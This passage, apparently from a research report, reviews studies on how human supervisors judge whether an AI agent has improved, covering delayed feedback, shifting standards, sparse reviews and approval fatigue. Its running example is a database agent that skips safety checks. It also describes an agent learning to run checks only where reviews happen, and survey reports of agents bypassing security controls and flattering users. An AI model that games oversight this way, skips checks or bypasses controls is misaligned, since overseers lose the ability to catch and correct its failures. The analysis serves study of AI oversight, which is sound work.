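This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what they changed, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described the advisors' mistakes. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games but did not prove that no better one existed. Their statistical model counts changes of approach but does not seem to adjust for how many games began with each approach. The difficulty also varied between games, which gave players another reason to play differently.

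Most importantly, the experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistakes, because everyone received the final score late and no group learned the effect of each decision immediately. Players could also watch both sides' scores during the game, so they had some early information. A supervisor who hears in June about damage from April waits much longer and probably has no running score.

The database agent makes another 1,600 changes in the eight weeks between an error and its discovery. The supervisor may also have given it access to a new table in May and accepted two updates. The supervisor may then withdraw the new access because that is the easiest change to make, even though an unchecked change in April caused the error. Parakh and Feigh's players similarly preferred the adjustment that seemed most natural after a loss.

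Delays also make failures harder to interpret when the agent is learning. A failure from April that surfaces in June is evidence about the agent's April policy, which may have changed since. A supervisor with a strong recency effect will tend to treat it as recent evidence because the news is recent. If the agent improved in May, failures from April will keep surfacing through June and make it seem no better than before.

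### When milder cases begin to count

A supervisor can also miss an improvement by gradually changing what they count as a failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical, a third ambiguous and a third harmless, according to other people's earlier ratings. This mix stayed the same for some students, while for others the share of unethical proposals fell to about 4%.

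As the unethical proposals became rare, students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. Students whose mix of proposals stayed the same were just as likely to reject the ambiguous ones at the end as at the beginning.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. In the first dot experiment, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and people began to call purplish dots blue. The shift also occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the decline was sudden. In another version, the researchers told some students to stay consistent and offered $10 to each of the five who did so best. The shift was smaller in this group than among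 students with no such instruction, but it remained. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift.

Levari and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements have no objectively correct answer. A student might reasonably take "blue" to mean blue compared with the other dots. But if the task is to report whether something has become less common, a shifting standard leads to the wrong answer.

For example, suppose the database agent skips 20 checks a week and runs another ten on an out-of-date copy of the data. The supervisor objects only to the skipped checks and counts 20 risky actions. Later the agent skips only ten, and the supervisor starts to see the ten checks on old copies as careless too. Counting both kinds, the supervisor again reaches 20, even though the agent has halved its worst habit.

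### With and without feedback

The experiments on missed targets and shifting standards seem to predict opposite errors. As failures become rarer, a reviewer may overlook more of them and exaggerate the improvement, or start counting milder cases as failures and miss the improvement. Lyu, Levari and colleagues found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that which error people make depends partly on whether they learn if they were right.

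In an online experiment, people judged whether dots were blue or purple, both with and without being told after each answer if it was correct. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 dots in each condition. Among the 51 people in the analysis, willingness to call a dot blue fell with feedback and rose without it when blue dots became rare.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can monitor. People who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "blue" less often. Without feedback, people notice only that "blue" answers have become less frequent. They may suspect that they are missing some, so they answer "blue" more often.

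An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback first did not widen their standard afterwards. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a related difference when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, did not reliably miss more, but they reported more targets that weren't there.

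The widening may be weaker in trained people. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more matches when matches were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, rarity did not shift their judgements in either direction.

Supervisors usually get partial feedback. If a supervisor flags an action and a colleague quickly checks it, the supervisor may learn that the flag was unnecessary. If the supervisor lets an action pass, nobody may check it, and a missed failure may surface only weeks later or not at all. Learning about false alarms sooner than misses might make the supervisor flag too little. If nobody checks the flagged actions either, the supervisor might flag too much. Lyu and colleagues did not test delayed or partial feedback, so these predictions are guesses.

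### When to widen the definition

Counting milder cases can be the right response to an improvement. In an example from Levari and colleagues, a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should be willing to count speckled ones as ripe, because the aim is to get the best fruit available. But a police officer who sees little violent crime should not begin to count jaywalking as assault, because the officer has to apply a standard that doesn't depend on what else happened that day.

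A supervisor has both kinds of task. When deciding what to fix next, it makes sense to lower the threshold for what counts as a problem as the worst problems disappear. Once the agent rarely skips checks, running them on old copies of the data may be its most dangerous remaining habit, and the supervisor now has time to deal with it. It also makes sense to widen the definition if someone discovers that a supposedly mild error causes serious harm, or if the agent moves from test data to customer records.

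To judge whether the agent has improved, the supervisor needs to use the same definition of a risky action for both periods. The supervisor can change the definition later by applying the new one to the old record as well. In the example, the old agent had 20 skipped checks and ten checks on old copies each week, or 30 risky actions under the wider definition. The new agent has 20 under that definition. The wider count shows an improvement of a third and the narrower one an improvement of a half, but comparing the old narrow count with the new wide one shows none. Recounting is possible only if the company kept enough detail about actions that nobody considered worth flagging at the time.

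## Can people tell whether an AI agent has learned?

A supervisor who keeps to one definition of a risky action may still fail to see that the agent has learned. People can tell when an agent they are watching goes from frequent errors to steady success. Smaller changes are harder to judge, and people sometimes see improvement or decline in a system that has stayed the same. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people watched a system that was learning, or that the researchers claimed was learning. All of these systems failed more often than a deployed agent does, and people could usually recognise an error within seconds.

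### Watching robots learn

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error. One had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. The researchers trained each robot until it succeeded five times in a row, saving copies of its policy along the way. They filmed the saved copies in order and cut each film into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each clip, participants estimated how far the robot had learned its task, as a percentage.

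The estimates rose from clip to clip for both robots. Participants thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the rewards the robots were earning.

Hilpert and colleagues used these estimates mainly to check that participants had recognised the learning, and they report no statistical test of them. Participants also knew they were watching a learner, and nobody saw a robot that learned nothing. Someone who assumed that later clips show a better robot would also have given rising estimates, although that assumption wouldn't explain why people noticed which robot was learning faster.

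The robots also improved far more than most deployed agents do. Suppose similar clips of the database agent each showed 30 changes. The old agent, which fails on 2% of its changes, would have no failures in 55% of its clips, and the improved agent would have none in 74%. A viewer who saw one clip of each would often see no failures in either.

### Goals the robot didn't have

After each clip, participants also answered open questions about the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. The researchers analysed 816 responses, four from each of 34 people for each of six clips. After the early clips, people often said that the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to find out about its surroundings, but such answers had almost disappeared by the last clips.

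The cleaning robot used a very simple method that stored an estimated value for each move from each square and adjusted the estimates as it went. It had no map of the room and made no plans, but many participants described it as reasoning. One thought it had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them to learn where the obstacles were.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, nine people watched a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake. One thought the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward included nothing for safety. An agent trained only to reach the exit will also learn to avoid the holes, because falling through the ice ends an attempt. The character's human appearance and a question about what was going on in its "brain" may have encouraged such answers. The larger study used robots and more neutral questions, and people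 still credited the robots with safety goals.

A supervisor who makes the same mistake may predict the agent's behaviour badly. Suppose the database agent starts running more safety checks because its training rewards finished jobs and failed changes delay them. The supervisor may conclude that the agent has become careful. But if the company then assigns it changes whose damage appears only after the job is finished, failures will no longer delay the job, and the agent may go back to skipping checks.

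### Nine errors, then six, then three

In another experiment, the researchers controlled exactly how much a system changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review a system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. Everyone saw three rounds of 30 images and 18 errors in total, but the errors came at different times:

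| Group | Errors in round 1 | Errors in round 2 | Errors in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Constant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Worsening | 3 | 6 | 9 |

About half the participants corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this more believable. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. In reality, the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance.

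At the end, participants rated how the system had changed, and the ratings differed between all three groups. Participants whose system improved gave ratings about 1.4 standard deviations more positive than those whose system stayed constant, whose ratings were about half a standard deviation more positive than those of participants whose system got worse. In a later paper, the same researchers wrote that varying the accuracy had produced no significant findings, but this is wrong for the ratings of change.

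Participants rated their trust in the system by how much they agreed with statements such as "The system performs reliably", and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. That is reasonable, since everyone had seen the same 18 errors in 90 images. Someone who judges reliability by the whole record would trust all three systems equally and could still correctly say which one had improved.

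The fixed error counts helped the participants. A fall from nine errors to three in 30 images just misses the usual 5% standard for a real change. A system with a constant 20% error rate would show a fall that large by chance about one time in 25, and people would presumably call that an improvement too.

### Corrections and trust

In Honeycutt and colleagues' study, people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked errors, whether or not it was improving. The effects were small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged the accuracy. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections, and less if it didn't, in line with research on human teams showing that people trust a leader who considers their input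 and lose trust in one who ignores it.

The researchers suggest that the time and effort of correcting an error make it easier to remember. A person who fixes 18 wrong boxes spends much more time on the system's failures than on the 72 images it got right. Similarly, a supervisor who repairs the database after every failure may have a worse opinion of the agent than a colleague who only reads the weekly count.

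The researchers also asked people who had corrected the boxes whether the system used their input correctly. Those whose system improved agreed more than those whose system stayed the same, but people whose system got worse did not differ reliably from either group. This last group had made most of their corrections in the final round, just before the question, so they may have remembered giving a lot of feedback and assumed that it had an effect.

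### Change that wasn't there

The same researchers then ran three experiments in which the systems' accuracy stayed at 80% in every round (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*). In the first experiment, 107 people checked the face-detection system. Their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, although it made six errors in each.

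People's estimates moved in the opposite direction when the system classified text. In the second experiment, 144 people read short passages from textbooks. The system labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. It mislabelled three of the 15 passages in every round, yet people's estimates of its accuracy rose each time. The third experiment repeated this with 94 people from a computer science department and varied the order of the passages, in case the later passages had happened to make the system look better. The estimates rose again, though the effect was weaker.

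A belief that feedback helps does not seem to explain this impression of improvement. Some participants in the text experiments saw an improvement even though they had no reason to think the system was learning. In the image experiment, the researchers told some people that the system was updating and others that it wasn't, and this made no detectable difference to their estimates or their trust.

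Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the nature of the task explains the difference. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so each error is obvious and counts against the system. The subject of a passage was just as clear, but people can disagree about which five words best reveal it. Participants may gradually have accepted how the system chose words and come to think better of its decisions.

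This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity by itself. The text system also gave reasons for its answers, and the face detector did not. Each round had half as many passages as images, and each passage took longer. Participants might also have become better at the task and confused their own improvement with the system's.

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, even when the system improved. The new image experiment does not fully support this, because the effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance and there was no significant effect on trust. People who corrected boxes rated the system's change more negatively than people who only marked errors, but the difference was barely significant. No system in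 the 2026 paper improved, so the claim about improving systems can only come from the 2020 study.

The new results may explain why the improving group in 2020 differed clearly from the constant group, while the worsening group did not. If people tend to think a steady face detector is getting worse, the constant group would have given ratings close to those of the worsening group. The support is weaker than two independent experiments would give, because the new image experiment reused some of the 2020 data.

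### The old version or the new one?

In the studies so far, people judged change from a single sequence of results. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) let people compare an agent's old and new policies side by side. The agent moved around a small grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, for lava and for every step. The 280 participants watched it play and corrected any move they disagreed with. The software then offered a new policy, choosing the one from a ready-made set that best matched the corrections so far. This happened five times.

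The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. One group then saw the old and new policies play on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a randomly chosen board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. After each comparison, participants chose which policy to keep. A fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

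An update counted as harmful if it lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards. People who had seen the same board again rejected only 42.0% of harmful updates, compared with 72.7% among those who had seen the board with the largest difference.

The same board was more useful for the narrower question of which policy did better on that board. When an update helped, people who saw the board again were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

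Solomon and colleagues attribute many of the wrong choices to people assuming that feedback always helps. But the replay may also have misled people. The software had picked the new policy because it agreed with their corrections, many of them made on the replayed board, so the policy was likely to look good there. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised the average across all boards. So at least 9% of updates, or about a quarter of those that did not help overall, still helped on the corrected board.

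If the updates were similar in the other groups, someone who judged every replay perfectly would still have accepted at least a quarter of the harmful updates. People may have made some of the remaining errors because they assumed that feedback helps, but the experiment can't show how many. The statistical tests also appear to treat several choices by one person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

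Participants did not seem to notice which replays were most useful. Those who saw the same board rated their replays 5.1 out of 7 for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, while those who saw the board with the largest difference rated theirs 4.6. A company that asks its supervisors which comparison they prefer might therefore choose the one that hides more of the harmful updates.

### Choosing what to compare

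The software needed the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference. This rule sets the exact number of points for every ball, step and contact with lava. A supervisor often has no such rule. The database agent's supervisor might know that a scrambled invoice is worse than a slow update, but not how much worse, and may not have thought of some kinds of harm.

If a company had the true rule and a realistic test environment, it could calculate which policy scored higher on average. The comparison would still help a supervisor understand what had changed, but nobody would need it to judge which policy was better.

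Seeing only the situation where two policies differ most can also mislead a supervisor about which is better. Suppose a new policy scores half a point more than the old one on 17 boards and six points less on an eighteenth. It gains 8.5 points and loses six, so it is slightly better on average, but the supervisor would see only the board where it does much worse. That board may be what a supervisor worried about rare disasters needs to see, but it is a poor guide to everyday performance.

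Earlier methods select revealing episodes without using the true scoring rule. According to Solomon and colleagues, Amir and Amir's method picks moments that are informative or surprising based on the agent's Q-values, its own estimates of the future reward from each possible action. The method therefore depends on how well the agent has learned what matters. If the database agent's estimates are similar for running and skipping a check, the method may leave out the skipped checks that the supervisor most needs to see.

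Amitai and Amir instead select the situations in which two policies disagree most. Their method shows where the agent's behaviour has changed, but the supervisor has to decide which behaviour is better. This could be fairly easy with the database agent. Suppose the company gives both versions the same 1,000 past requests on a copy of the data. The old version skips the check on 100 requests, and the new one skips it on 50 of those. The versions then differ only on the other 50, which the supervisor can read in an afternoon.

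Giving both versions the same requests also prevents a harder or easier month from distorting the comparison, and it can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the new version fails on 1% of requests instead of 2%, and never fails where the old version succeeded. The difference then meets the usual 5% standard if there are at least six requests on which only the old version failed. A test of about 790 requests would produce that many four times out of five. Comparing two separate periods instead takes 2,300 actions in each.

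Comparing the old and new versions of an agent on the same requests won't always give a clear answer. The new version may fail on some requests that the old one handled well, and many agents respond differently to the same request each time, so some differences would be due to chance. The company also has to keep a working copy of the old version. And if damage normally takes weeks to appear, an afternoon's test won't show it.

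### Relying on a system that improved

Seeing a system learn can also change how much people use it. In *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 452 people were asked to forecast the number of calls to a call centre. In eight practice rounds, some participants saw a computer program's forecast and then the true number. For one group, the program's error fell from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. For another, it fluctuated around an average of 5.5% and also ended at 4.5%.

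A bonus depended on the ninth round. Participants made a forecast, saw the program's forecast and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

On average, participants gave a weight of 63.6% to forecasts from the program that had improved and 39.9% to forecasts from the one that hadn't. If a participant first forecast 5,000 calls and the program forecast 6,000, the participant's revised forecast would be about 5,640 with the improved program and 5,400 with the other.

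People relied more on the improving program even though its average error over the eight rounds was higher, at 6.3%. This was sensible, because the large errors came early. In the last four rounds its average error was under 4.8%, lower than the other program's overall average. So the experiment can't fully separate the appeal of learning from the appeal of good recent forecasts. In a pretest, other participants rated the improving advisors higher for learning, so they had probably noticed the improvement.

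Berger and colleagues found no such benefit when the advice supposedly came from a human expert. Participants gave the advice a weight of 54.9% when the expert improved and 64.2% when the expert didn't. People may already expect a human to learn, so they learn little from seeing it happen. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought humans were much better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

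This experiment measured how much participants relied on advice they could check within moments. It doesn't show whether people would give an improving agent more freedom when its failures are rare or take weeks to appear. Participants also saw the improvement as eight precise error figures, a much clearer record than most supervisors have.

### New explanations for the same decisions

Supervisors may also read an agent's explanations for its actions, and these can change after an update even if its decisions don't. Wang and Yin (2023) tested this in *Watch Out for Updates* with an AI model that helped people decide whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on their loans. Partway through, they updated the model's explanations in different ways for different groups, but everyone working on the same task received the same recommendations.

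Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the recommendations. In the loan task, where most people had some prior knowledge, their trust and satisfaction changed with how well the new explanations matched what they already believed. This was partly because they thought the model's accuracy had changed.

A supervisor could make a similar mistake with the database agent. Before the agent is updated, it might record a skipped check without comment. After the update, it might add that the change was small and affected only a test column. If it still skips the same checks, its risk-taking hasn't changed, but the supervisor may find the reason convincing and conclude that the agent now chooses its shortcuts carefully.

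An update can also make what a supervisor has learned about the agent less useful. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports experiments in which people worked with an AI system through many cycles. When an update conflicted with what a person had learned about the system, their combined performance got worse.

Suppose three of the database agent's four weekly failures involve billing and one involves shipping. The supervisor checks only billing changes and catches all three billing failures, so one failure a week gets through. After an update, the agent has two failures a week, both involving shipping. If the supervisor still checks only billing, both failures get through, twice as many as before, even though the agent's failure rate has halved.

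### Why some people see improvement and others decline

People start with different expectations about whether software learns. Dietvorst's participants thought algorithms were poor at learning, while Wang and Yin cite research suggesting that novices may expect an AI model to correct its own errors. These expectations probably matter most when people have little evidence, like those who saw the old and new policies on only one board. In the face-detection study, people had 90 clear results to judge from, and telling them that the system was learning had no detectable effect.

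People's judgments may also depend on the question they are asked. To estimate a system's accuracy, they have to recall its results, and the errors they had to correct may come to mind first. When they choose between an old and a new policy, they are deciding whether to keep something their own corrections helped produce. They may be reluctant to discard that work, though no experiment here tested this.

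Assuming that an agent has improved is also often correct. In the group that had to accept every update to the grid agent, about two-thirds of the updates helped overall. A person who knew only this would do best to accept every update, including all the harmful ones. When most updates help, a supervisor can therefore judge most of them correctly without ever catching a harmful one.

Two people in one company may form opposite impressions of the same agent. A technician who restores scrambled invoices deals with obvious errors that take effort to fix, much like the people who corrected boxes around faces. A manager who reads the agent's reasons for skipping checks is more like the people who read the highlighted words. Even if the agent hasn't changed after three months, the technician may report that it is getting worse and the manager that it is getting better.

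## How does the supervisor's own behaviour change what can be seen?

The technician and the manager disagreed about an unchanged agent because each saw a different part of its work. A supervisor's opinion of an agent also affects which parts of its work they see next. Someone who trusts an agent gives it more to do and checks its work less closely. The work it gets affects how many failures occur, and how closely the supervisor checks affects how many are found. The failures that are found then affect how much the supervisor trusts the agent the following month.

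*Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives some evidence for the first step in this loop. People's trust in an AI assistant correlated with how much they relied on its next piece of advice, and those with very high or very low trust tended to misjudge when to rely on it. However, they were taking advice rather than supervising an agent that acted by itself.

### Fewer reviews, fewer known failures

Suppose the database agent consistently fails four times a week, and nobody learns of a failure unless the supervisor reviews that change. At first the supervisor reviews a random half of the changes and finds two failures a week on average. After a few good weeks, the supervisor reviews only 20% and finds an average of 0.8. Known failures have fallen by 60%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

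The supervisor can correct for this by dividing the count by the share of changes reviewed, since 0.8 divided by 20% is four. But each failure found then counts as five, so the weekly estimate jumps between zero, five and ten. Reviewing fewer changes also means more weeks in which the supervisor finds no failures, from 14% of weeks when reviewing half of the changes to 45% at a fifth and 67% at a tenth. A supervisor who cuts back after each week with no failures found therefore makes another such week more likely.

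Real shifts in the rate also take longer to detect when the supervisor reviews less. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, the supervisor must review about 2,300 changes from each period. That takes 23 weeks per period if they review half of the changes, and more than a year if they review a fifth.

The reverse can happen after an alarming failure. If the supervisor goes back from reviewing 20% of changes to reviewing 50%, known failures rise from 0.8 to 2 a week even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent now seems to fail two and a half times as often, which appears to justify the supervisor's alarm.

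The distortion is smaller when the supervisor learns of some failures without reviewing the work. If customers always report two of the four failures, cutting reviews from 50% to 20% lowers the number of known failures by only a fifth, from 3 to 2.4.

Dividing the number of failures found by the share of changes reviewed gives a reliable total only if the reviews are random, and supervisors have good reason to look where they expect trouble. Suppose the riskiest fifth of the changes contains 60% of the week's 4 failures. A supervisor who reviews that fifth will find 2.4 failures a week on average, and dividing by 20% gives 12, three times the true number. Without some random reviews as well, the supervisor can't tell how many failures the other changes contain.

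### The hot stove effect

A supervisor who loses trust in an agent may take work away from it altogether, leaving nothing to review. If the agent later improves at that work, perhaps in a test environment or through an update, the supervisor won't see it. Denrell and March (2001) named this kind of problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that the name refers to a cat that would never jump even on a cold stove.

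The effect occurs because people who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it avoid it and never find out.

For example, suppose 1,000 supervisors each try an agent on 50 billing changes, and every agent has a true failure rate of 2%. About 264 supervisors will see two or more failures. If they all withdraw the billing work, their estimates of the failure rate will stay at 4.8% on average. The other 736 continue, and although many were too optimistic at first because they had seen no failures, further results bring their estimates close to 2%. Across all 1,000 supervisors, the average estimate settles at about 2.7%. If an update then halves every agent's failure rate, the 264 who withdrew the work will not see the improvement.

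Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), that the bias remains even if a bad impression makes people choose an option less often rather than stop choosing it. A supervisor who cuts an agent from 200 changes a week to 20 can still discover that its failure rate has halved, but collecting 2,300 changes will take more than two years instead of twelve weeks.

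### Learning which beans to eat

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested the mechanism with a computer game. Players met beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating some kinds gave the player ten points of energy, and eating others took ten away. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and decided every time whether to eat. They learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards they sorted the beans into good and bad, correctly identifying about 77% of the bad ones but only 61% of the good ones.

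The second experiment tested whether people recognised bad beans better because they pay more attention to losses or because they lacked information about the beans they rejected. Half of the 208 students in the analysis also learned what each rejected bean would have done. They recognised good and bad beans equally well, while the other half again did much better with the bad ones. Greater attention to losses should have affected both groups, so the missing information seems to explain the difference.

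Two further experiments encouraged some players to eat more. In one, some players could gain ten points from a good bean and lose two from a bad one, while others could gain two and lose ten. The first group ate 73% of the beans and the second 63%. The difference between how well players recognised bad beans and how well they recognised good ones was smaller in the first group.

Players also tended to assume that unfamiliar beans were bad, even when they had received full information about the earlier ones. A supervisor who has seen a billing failure may likewise withhold similar work from the agent, and so see even less of what it can do.

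The beans never changed, so the experiment can't show how long people would overlook an improvement. The closest evidence is the earlier gambling experiment, in which people chose an improving option less often when they saw only the results of their own choices.

A supervisor who trusts an agent too much may also go uncorrected. Players who ate a bad bean lost points at once, but a supervisor who gives an agent more work often reviews less of it, and so may not see the failures that would correct their opinion.

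### Trusted with harder work

Supervisors also change the failure rate itself when they change what they ask an agent to do. Suppose the database agent makes 160 simple changes a week, of which 1% fail, and 40 hard ones, of which 6% fail. That gives the usual four failures. Then the supervisor may leave the mix alone, reward the agent with harder work, or take the hard work away:

| Case | Simple changes | Hard changes | Failures a week | Failure rate |
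|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 160, 1% fail | 40, 6% fail | 4 | 2% |
| Agent improves, same work | 160, 0.5% fail | 40, 3% fail | 2 | 1% |
| Agent improves, gets harder work | 60, 0.5% fail | 140, 3% fail | 4.5 | 2.25% |
| No improvement, hard work withdrawn | 200, 1% fail | None | 2 | 1% |

In the third case, the agent has halved its failure rate on both kinds of work, but its overall failure rate has risen. In the fourth, the agent has learned nothing, yet its figures match those of the improved agent. Outside events changed the work in the harder month after the takeover, but here the supervisor changes the work in response to the agent's record. The distortion therefore tends to appear just when the supervisor believes something has changed.

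Comparing simple changes with simple ones and hard with hard would reveal the improvement, but it takes longer. At the original mix of simple and hard changes, by the earlier formula, the supervisor needs about 19 weeks in each period to detect the improvement on hard changes and 29 weeks on simple ones. Detecting it in the combined record takes less than 12 weeks in each period, provided the mix stays the same.

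Users of real agents may be shifting their work in this way. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify and sort complaints about agents posted on Reddit from January 2025 to June 2026. The share of reported failures in which an agent ignored instructions or strayed from a plan fell from 31% to 21%. The share in which an agent ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and that people then gave them larger tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste resources. This is only one possible reading, because the figures are shares of all complaints. When one share falls, the others must rise in total, even if no agent has become worse at anything.

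### Is it complacent to look less often?

A supervisor's attention can also fade without any decision to review less. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed high for some people, stayed low for others, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest.

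After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were much worse at noticing the automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whether or not the reliability was constant. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made busy people complacent.

A slowly learning agent probably feels more like the constant system than like one that switches every ten minutes. Most supervisors also have other work. Their attention may therefore fade during the weeks when they are trying to judge whether failures are becoming rarer. However, the simulation lasted only a couple of hours, and a supervisor can return to a log the next day.

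Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki replied in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several tasks can't watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. It can also be rational to check a reliable system less often. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required.

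*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates how often people should check the one automated task in a flight simulation. In this model, they should check reliable automation as often as unreliable automation. Measured against the model, people in an earlier experiment who had used steady, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants did. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they were growing complacent.

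Reducing reviews can be sensible for the database agent. If a review takes four minutes and a repair takes five hours, as assumed earlier, reviewing every change is worthwhile only if more than about 1.3% of changes fail.

This calculation leaves out what the supervisor learns about the agent from reviews. If a supervisor sensibly stops reviewing at 1% and an update then raises the rate back to 2%, the supervisor can learn that reviews are worthwhile again only from failures that surface without them. The supervisor has equally little evidence whether the decision to stop was careless or good.

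### When approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the supervisor a record of approvals and refusals. A rising approval rate can mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor has become less careful. Suppose the database agent asks about all 200 changes and a careful supervisor refuses the 20 that lack a safety check, so the approval rate is 90%. If the agent learns to skip only 10 checks, the rate rises to 95%. It also rises to 95% if the agent still skips 20 checks and the supervisor, tired of the requests, approves half of the unchecked changes.

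*The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests, because most requests may deserve approval.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents wears down the people who oversee them. The position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users must follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions while pursuing their own goals. Frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it. They warn that a supervisor may disagree with an agent less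 often because the supervisor has become more acquiescent, even though the agent has not changed.

They add that poor oversight could change the agent too. If developers treat approvals as signs of success, training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that tired people readily accept. Cursor retrains Composer on its users' responses, so those responses can influence an agent's training. In the database example, suppose the supervisor reviews only billing changes and training penalises only the failures the supervisor finds. The agent may then learn to run its safety checks on billing and skip them on shipping, in which case the known failures would disappear while the shipping failures continued.

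This training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential one and give no case in which approvals by tired supervisors made an agent worse. Much of their evidence on fading skills comes from other settings, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts of working with agents. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, which demand more attention. That is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

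### The failures that users remember

Supervisors who rely on memory may have an even less complete record. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to agents. Only 36 could describe a specific failure without prompting, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure that the researchers had found on Reddit. Each person then read short scenarios about five of the kinds, and every one of the 23 was familiar to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

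The number of people who had experienced a type of failure was unrelated to how often people recalled it or how often it appeared on Reddit. The study counts any behaviour that differs from what the user expected as a failure, so many of these failures, including flattery, did no serious harm.

The survey's figures also depend on what people had noticed. Only five of 17 people knew of an agent bypassing a security control, but others may have had this happen without noticing. People rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Suppose the database agent has three failures a week that customers complain about and one that quietly exposes private records. If it learns to avoid the first three, its known failures will drop to zero while the most serious one continues.

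Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a kind of failure considered it less serious than people who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. This seems to contradict the hot stove effect, but the researchers deliberately recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part.

### What usage data can't show

Anthropic's study of Claude Code has the most detailed first-hand figures on approval habits. Experienced users skip approvals more often, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The more frequent interruptions are some evidence that these users are still paying attention.

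However, the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how often the agent fails. According to Claude's own classification, people interrupted in 32% of cases to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, they interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

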